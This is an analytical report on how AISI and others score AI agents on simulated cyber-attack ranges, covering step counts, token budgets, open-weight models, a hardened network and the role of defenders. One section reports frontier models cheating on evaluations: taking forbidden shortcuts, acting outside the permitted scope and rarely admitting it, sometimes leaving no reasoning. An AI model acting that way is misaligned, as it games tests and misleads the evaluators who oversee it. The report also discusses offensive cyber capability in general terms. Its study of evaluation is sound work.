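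In all three rows, the unfinished runs got further than the formula predicts, which suggests that failures cluster late in the attack. One likely reason is that some of the later steps are harder. Another is the token limit, since an agent that works slowly but steadily will run out of tokens late in the route even if every step is equally difficult. The two scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a list of the last step reached in each run, with the tokens used, would help.

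Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 averaged almost the same number of steps, 16 and 17 out of 32, but only Kimi K3 finished a run. The binary score captures this difference. One finished run shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, which an average below 32 cannot show by itself. But under the binary score alone, Opus 4.6 would look no better than a model that never got past the first step.

Step counts are not comparable between ranges. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower less often than The Last Ones, although Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps. By the same formula, its results imply a success rate per step of 84% on Cooling Tower and 98% on The Last Ones, so the steps in Cooling Tower were evidently much harder.

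### More tokens, more steps

AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used so far, which shows what the score would have been with a smaller budget. No model in AISI's tests had finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every model would therefore have had zero completions, but the models would still have differed in the average number of steps completed.

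The curves need careful reading because the number of runs changes along them. In AISI's April chart, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. If those five happened to get further than the others, the average would rise after 10 million tokens even if no agent had made further progress. The two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, never had more than 10 million tokens, so the chart cannot show how they would have done with 100 million.

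McFadyen and colleagues measured whether each model was still improving when it reached the limit. For The Last Ones, with its limit of 100 million tokens, their measure is:

g = (y(100 million) − y(50 million)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the average percentage of steps completed after that many tokens, and g is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if g is below 1. Three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones had g above 1 at the limit. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the necessary skills, and Mythos Preview at a high one.

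The threshold is very low for a single range. A g of 1 corresponds to an average gain of about 0.1 steps between 50 and 100 million tokens. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run raises the average by 0.2 steps, which is enough for the model to count as "still improving".

AISI reported in its April post that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. That post covered the first version, while McFadyen and colleagues used the newer one, so both descriptions may be right. A strong model's curve must also flatten eventually, because a run that has completed all 32 steps cannot improve further. If six of ten runs have finished, for example, only the other four can raise the average.

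McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing results across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. The range shows defenders what attackers could do with anything from a little money to a lot. A score at 100 million tokens is a lower bound on what an attacker willing to spend more could achieve.

### Open-weight models on the same range

Developers of closed models can monitor users, block requests and withdraw access. They lose most of that control once they publish a model's weights, which people can copy and run privately. AISI therefore tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

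In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even at release.

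Kimi K3, released on 16 July, did better than both. It averaged 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6, which was released in February. This fits AISI's estimate of the gap. Kimi K3 was still far behind the US models that averaged 28.5 steps.

The evaluators switched off the US models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do and understates how much help an ordinary user could get from Kimi K3 relative to its US competitors.

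Runs with equal token budgets also differ widely in price. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run costs as much as about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra runs add little if they all stall at the same step, but they could matter for a model that sometimes finishes.

### What makes these networks easier to attack

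AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has access, so completing one covers only the steps after initial access.

AISI's agents also faced no active defenders on these ranges and none of the usual defensive software. In a defended office, someone might notice the attack and disconnect the workstation, or change the stolen password before the agent could use it. A run of 100 million tokens would give defenders plenty of activity to notice.

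Agents also lose nothing by raising alarms. This favours noisy methods, such as trying many passwords or exploits in turn. The four tools in Holm and Helgeson's tests, for instance, each set off thousands of alerts per run without being blocked. A scoring rule that ended the run after a serious alert could produce a very different ranking, because it would give careful agents an advantage they don't have under AISI's scoring.

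AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. By the summer, those models were completing most of their runs on The Last Ones and had little room left to improve on it. AISI moved on to harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes as having stronger security and no planted attack route.

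### Completions by forbidden means

Pass-or-fail scoring also relies on the agent reaching the objective by permitted means. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

AISI used a language model to look for cheating in the records of its flag-finding tasks. All five models it examined attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

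| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, since the monitoring model can miss cases. But the rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so it would be wrong to subtract them from the models' success rates. The rates also come from separate tasks and may not apply to long attacks.

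There is a little evidence from ranges on whether agents stay within the permitted scope. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July, in which seven models attacked an existing range and a new one. In 10 runs (8%), an agent acted outside the permitted scope. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to correctly configured tests, although some agents broke the rules even with the right instructions.

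When a test has only ten runs, one improper completion can noticeably change the score. An agent that finishes three runs scores 30%. If a reviewer finds that it broke the rules by taking a shortcut in one of them, the score falls to 20% if the evaluators count that run as a failure, or to 22% if they discard it. Either way, they still don't know whether the agent would have finished by the intended route if the shortcut had been closed.

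Step scores can help reviewers find such runs. If an agent reaches the database without completing the steps that should lead there, reviewers should check how it got there. The agent may have cheated or found a legitimate route that the designers overlooked. A binary score would record either case as an ordinary completion.

AISI says that people review the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. Reviewers cannot rely on the models to report their own behaviour, because when asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning in 87% of the cases in which it cheated. In those cases, a reviewer would have to recognise the shortcut from the agent's actions, and in a long cyber range run it could be a few commands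 among thousands.

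## December 2026: a hardened network with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it had built. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not plant a route to the objective. Nobody could therefore be sure beforehand that one existed. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design and found no complete route.

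### A company network built to resist attack

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for the company's corporate, management and research parts. Each forest has its own accounts and administrators, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others.

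Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, which should keep their passwords off the machines an intruder is likely to reach first. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Encryption would have stopped Bob, the fictional insider in the 2005 planning study, from reading the administrator's password as it crossed the network. The range also has automated endpoint protection, software that looks for suspicious activity on a machine and can block it.

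The agent started on a Linux machine with a network connection but no working login and no internet access. It had to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. An intruder can use such a hash to log in as the administrator without cracking it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI gave the models no hints beyond this objective and counted a run as solved only if the model submitted the correct hash.

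| Model | Runs solved | 95% lower bound for the success rate | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

The lower bounds are calculated from the counts with the same exact method as the intervals for The Last Ones. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so leaving that run out is reasonable. If it were counted as a failure, the model's lower bound would fall to about 62%.

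The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved it in none of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released about four months later in November, solved it in all twelve. AISI cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

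### Scoring without a list of steps

AISI could count steps on The Last Ones because its designers had planned the route. Zero Energy has no planned route to divide into steps, so its main score is binary again. The check resembles a CTF's, but an agent must carry out a whole intrusion to obtain the correct string.

Little information is lost about the two Astra models. But GPT-5.6 Sol's zero could mean either that it never logged in to any machine or that it took over two of the three forests and then ran out of time.

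A score of zero is also harder to interpret on a range with no planted route. An agent that failed on The Last Ones had missed a route known to exist. Until an agent succeeded on Zero Energy, a failure there could have meant either that the agent was weak or that the network was secure. The Astra runs proved that a route existed in the version AISI tested, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show a limit of that model in that setup. If AISI fixes the weaknesses the models used, failures will again be ambiguous.

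Evaluators could still give credit for results that matter to any company, such as control of each forest. But an agent that went straight to the research forest would get less credit because its attack was more direct, as it would with planted milestones.

Irregular gets a graded score differently, by sorting challenges by difficulty. Its FrontierCyber tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, set objectives on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted vulnerability or predefined route. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly equal scores suggest that the difficulty labels do not always match what a model finds hard. Building many such challenges is also more practical than building many networks the size of Zero Energy.

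Time and cost help separate models that solve every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was a little over a third of GPT-6 Astra's, and it cost about 60% less. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker who cared mainly about speed could start twelve runs at once and stop the others when the first one finished. At the median run's rate of about $11 an hour, twelve runs of that length would cost roughly $700. But on a monitored network, twelve agents would give defenders much more activity to notice.

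Evaluators have to read the transcripts to learn how an agent got in, because they can't tell from the time or cost of the attack. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. The models drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It takes more skill than finding a planted password, and a system such as Incalmo, which gives the model a prepared list of actions, might not have included a suitable one.

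### A head start from a faulty router

AISI intended the agents to break into the company's external hosts first, but a mistake in the range's router let them reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly from their starting machine. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the evaluation therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". This would be like connecting the tester's laptop behind the web server in the office network.

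The most serious caveat is that the agents started inside the network, which removes a whole stage of the intrusion. The results are good evidence of what the models can do inside a hardened network, but they don't show that the models could have got in from outside. The agents still had no passwords, so their position resembled cochise's on GOAD, although they faced much stronger defences.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If a model succeeds only from the inside, evaluators will know that the external hosts stopped it, which they could not learn from a single binary score from the outside.

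Some Windows protections were also off, including Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in an isolated part of memory. It did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Turning it off may have made passwords and hashes easier to steal, and the objective was itself a hash. The range's software updates dated from before September 2026, while AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A company that installs updates promptly would have fixed some weaknesses by then, although the agents had no internet access to look up newly published ones.

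Which way the network's size biases the result is less clear. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. A larger network would give an agent more to search and remember, but it would probably also contain more forgotten accounts and outdated machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

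AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and it describes the results as a minimum. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent might improve them.

### What AISI and the NCSC conclude

AISI concludes that both Astra models can autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened company network with no known attack route. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI sees this as evidence of substantial progress, faster than it had forecast, even though it had been raising its forecasts all year.

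The router fault weakens the claim that the network had "no known attack route". The designers did not plant a route, but they accidentally left an opening at the start. The models still had to find their own way from there to the administrator's hash, and did so in all 23 completed runs.

AISI does not claim that criminals could now do the same. They would have to get past the safeguards and monitoring on public models, gain access to a real network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. The evaluation did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

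The result is also relevant to OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" in cyber security if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition because the agents received an objective and had to work out the attack themselves. Infobae reports that the results support OpenAI's decision to class both Astra models as Critical. They support it only partially, because AISI tested one hardened network and the agents skipped the entry stage.

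NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) discusses the consequences for organisations. Its author, Haigh, considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. He bases this on both the test and the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds in real networks.

Haigh also says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The two positions are compatible, because a model could break into many poorly defended companies and still fail against a well-defended one.

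Haigh expects open-weight models to have similar capabilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the best models by four to six months. A lag of that length after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would mean early 2027. He advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, install updates on internet-facing systems within hours, and take offline any old systems they cannot update or monitor.

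### Adding someone who fights back

Endpoint protection on Zero Energy could respond automatically to a suspicious action, but no security team was there to investigate it. RAND argued in 2026 that evaluators should test attacking agents against active defenders.

The Swedish cyber range experiment supports that argument. Nobody responded to the thousands of alerts Lore triggered, so its 97% compromise rate measures its performance on an unattended network. A defender who acted on even one early alert might have cut off the route to many of the machines.

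According to Diario TI, Haigh believes attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but points out that detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run could have started after staff left for the evening and finished before midnight.

The outcome can depend heavily on the network. In a 2026 study with AI defenders, all ten experiments on the enterprise range ended in compromise, while all ten on the military range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. If compromise had been equally likely on both ranges, a split this complete would occur only about once in 90,000 such comparisons.

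The average compromise rate across the two ranges is 50%, which is not representative of either. The counts also do not show why the ranges differed. The military network may have been harder to attack, its defenders may have had better information, or the rules may have favoured them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the network and attacker the same while changing the defender.

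A stalemate also needs its own category in the results. An intruder who has not reached the objective but still controls several machines remains a danger, and may already have copied valuable files. Counting such a run as a successful defence overstates the defender's performance.

### What detection would add to a score

With defenders present, an attack becomes a race. If defenders need some time to notice the intruder and more time to remove them, the attacker wins when:

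time to objective < time to detection + time to respond

If a security team noticed an intruder after four hours and took another eight to remove them, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would have finished with more than six hours to spare, but at least half of its runs would have been too slow. The binary score of 12 out of 12 does not reflect these differences in speed.

Defenders could also detect the intruder at any time. The table shows the chance that an attack of a given length would finish if the defenders had a constant chance of removing the intruder each hour. The three lengths are the duration of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run and the median durations for the two Astra models.

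| Hourly chance of removal | 5.3 hours | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 5% | 76% | 45% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 20% | 1% |

At 5% an hour, a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would be about four times as likely to finish as a typical GPT-6 Astra run, although the two models tied on Zero Energy. These figures illustrate the effect of time and do not predict either model's performance. Some parts of an attack are easier to detect than others, and an agent that knew about the defenders might work more slowly to avoid detection.

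Evaluators could get a first estimate without adding defenders. They could record when the first serious alert occurs in each ordinary run, then count how many runs reach the objective within one hour, eight hours and a day of it. Readers could use the response time closest to their own security team's. But the agents in those runs would have no reason to avoid detection, so the estimate would probably be too low for an agent told to do so. It could also be too high, because the agents would never have had to recover from losing a stolen password or a connection.

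A fair test of detection also needs ordinary activity on the network. Suppose staff generate 100,000 harmless events a day and an attacker generates ten suspicious ones. A detector that catches 90% of the attacker's events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would give the security team nine real alerts and 100 false ones. On a range without users, the team would receive only the nine real alerts, which would make its job far too easy. Zero Energy had no real users, so evaluators would have to simulate some before a defender's success on it meant much.

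Defenders also need their own score. A team that disconnected every machine at the first alert would stop most attacks, but it would also stop the company from working. Evaluators could count the ordinary tasks that simulated staff completed during the attack and deduct credit for needless shutdowns.

Once both sides can act, the attacker's success rate depends on the defender's skill. The same agent might win 80% of its runs against one defender and 20% against another, and its rate could fall from one year to the next only because defenders improved. To compare agents, evaluators would therefore need to test each one against the same defender with the same tools and instructions.

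Irregular tests evasion separately, as one of three kinds of self-contained challenge. Such tests are cheaper than staffing a range with defenders, and they can show whether a model knows how to avoid a particular detector. Like other single-step tests, they are a poor guide to a long intrusion, because the risk of failure accumulates with each step. If an agent has a 98% chance of going unnoticed with each action, independently of the others, it has only about a 36% chance of completing 50 actions unnoticed.
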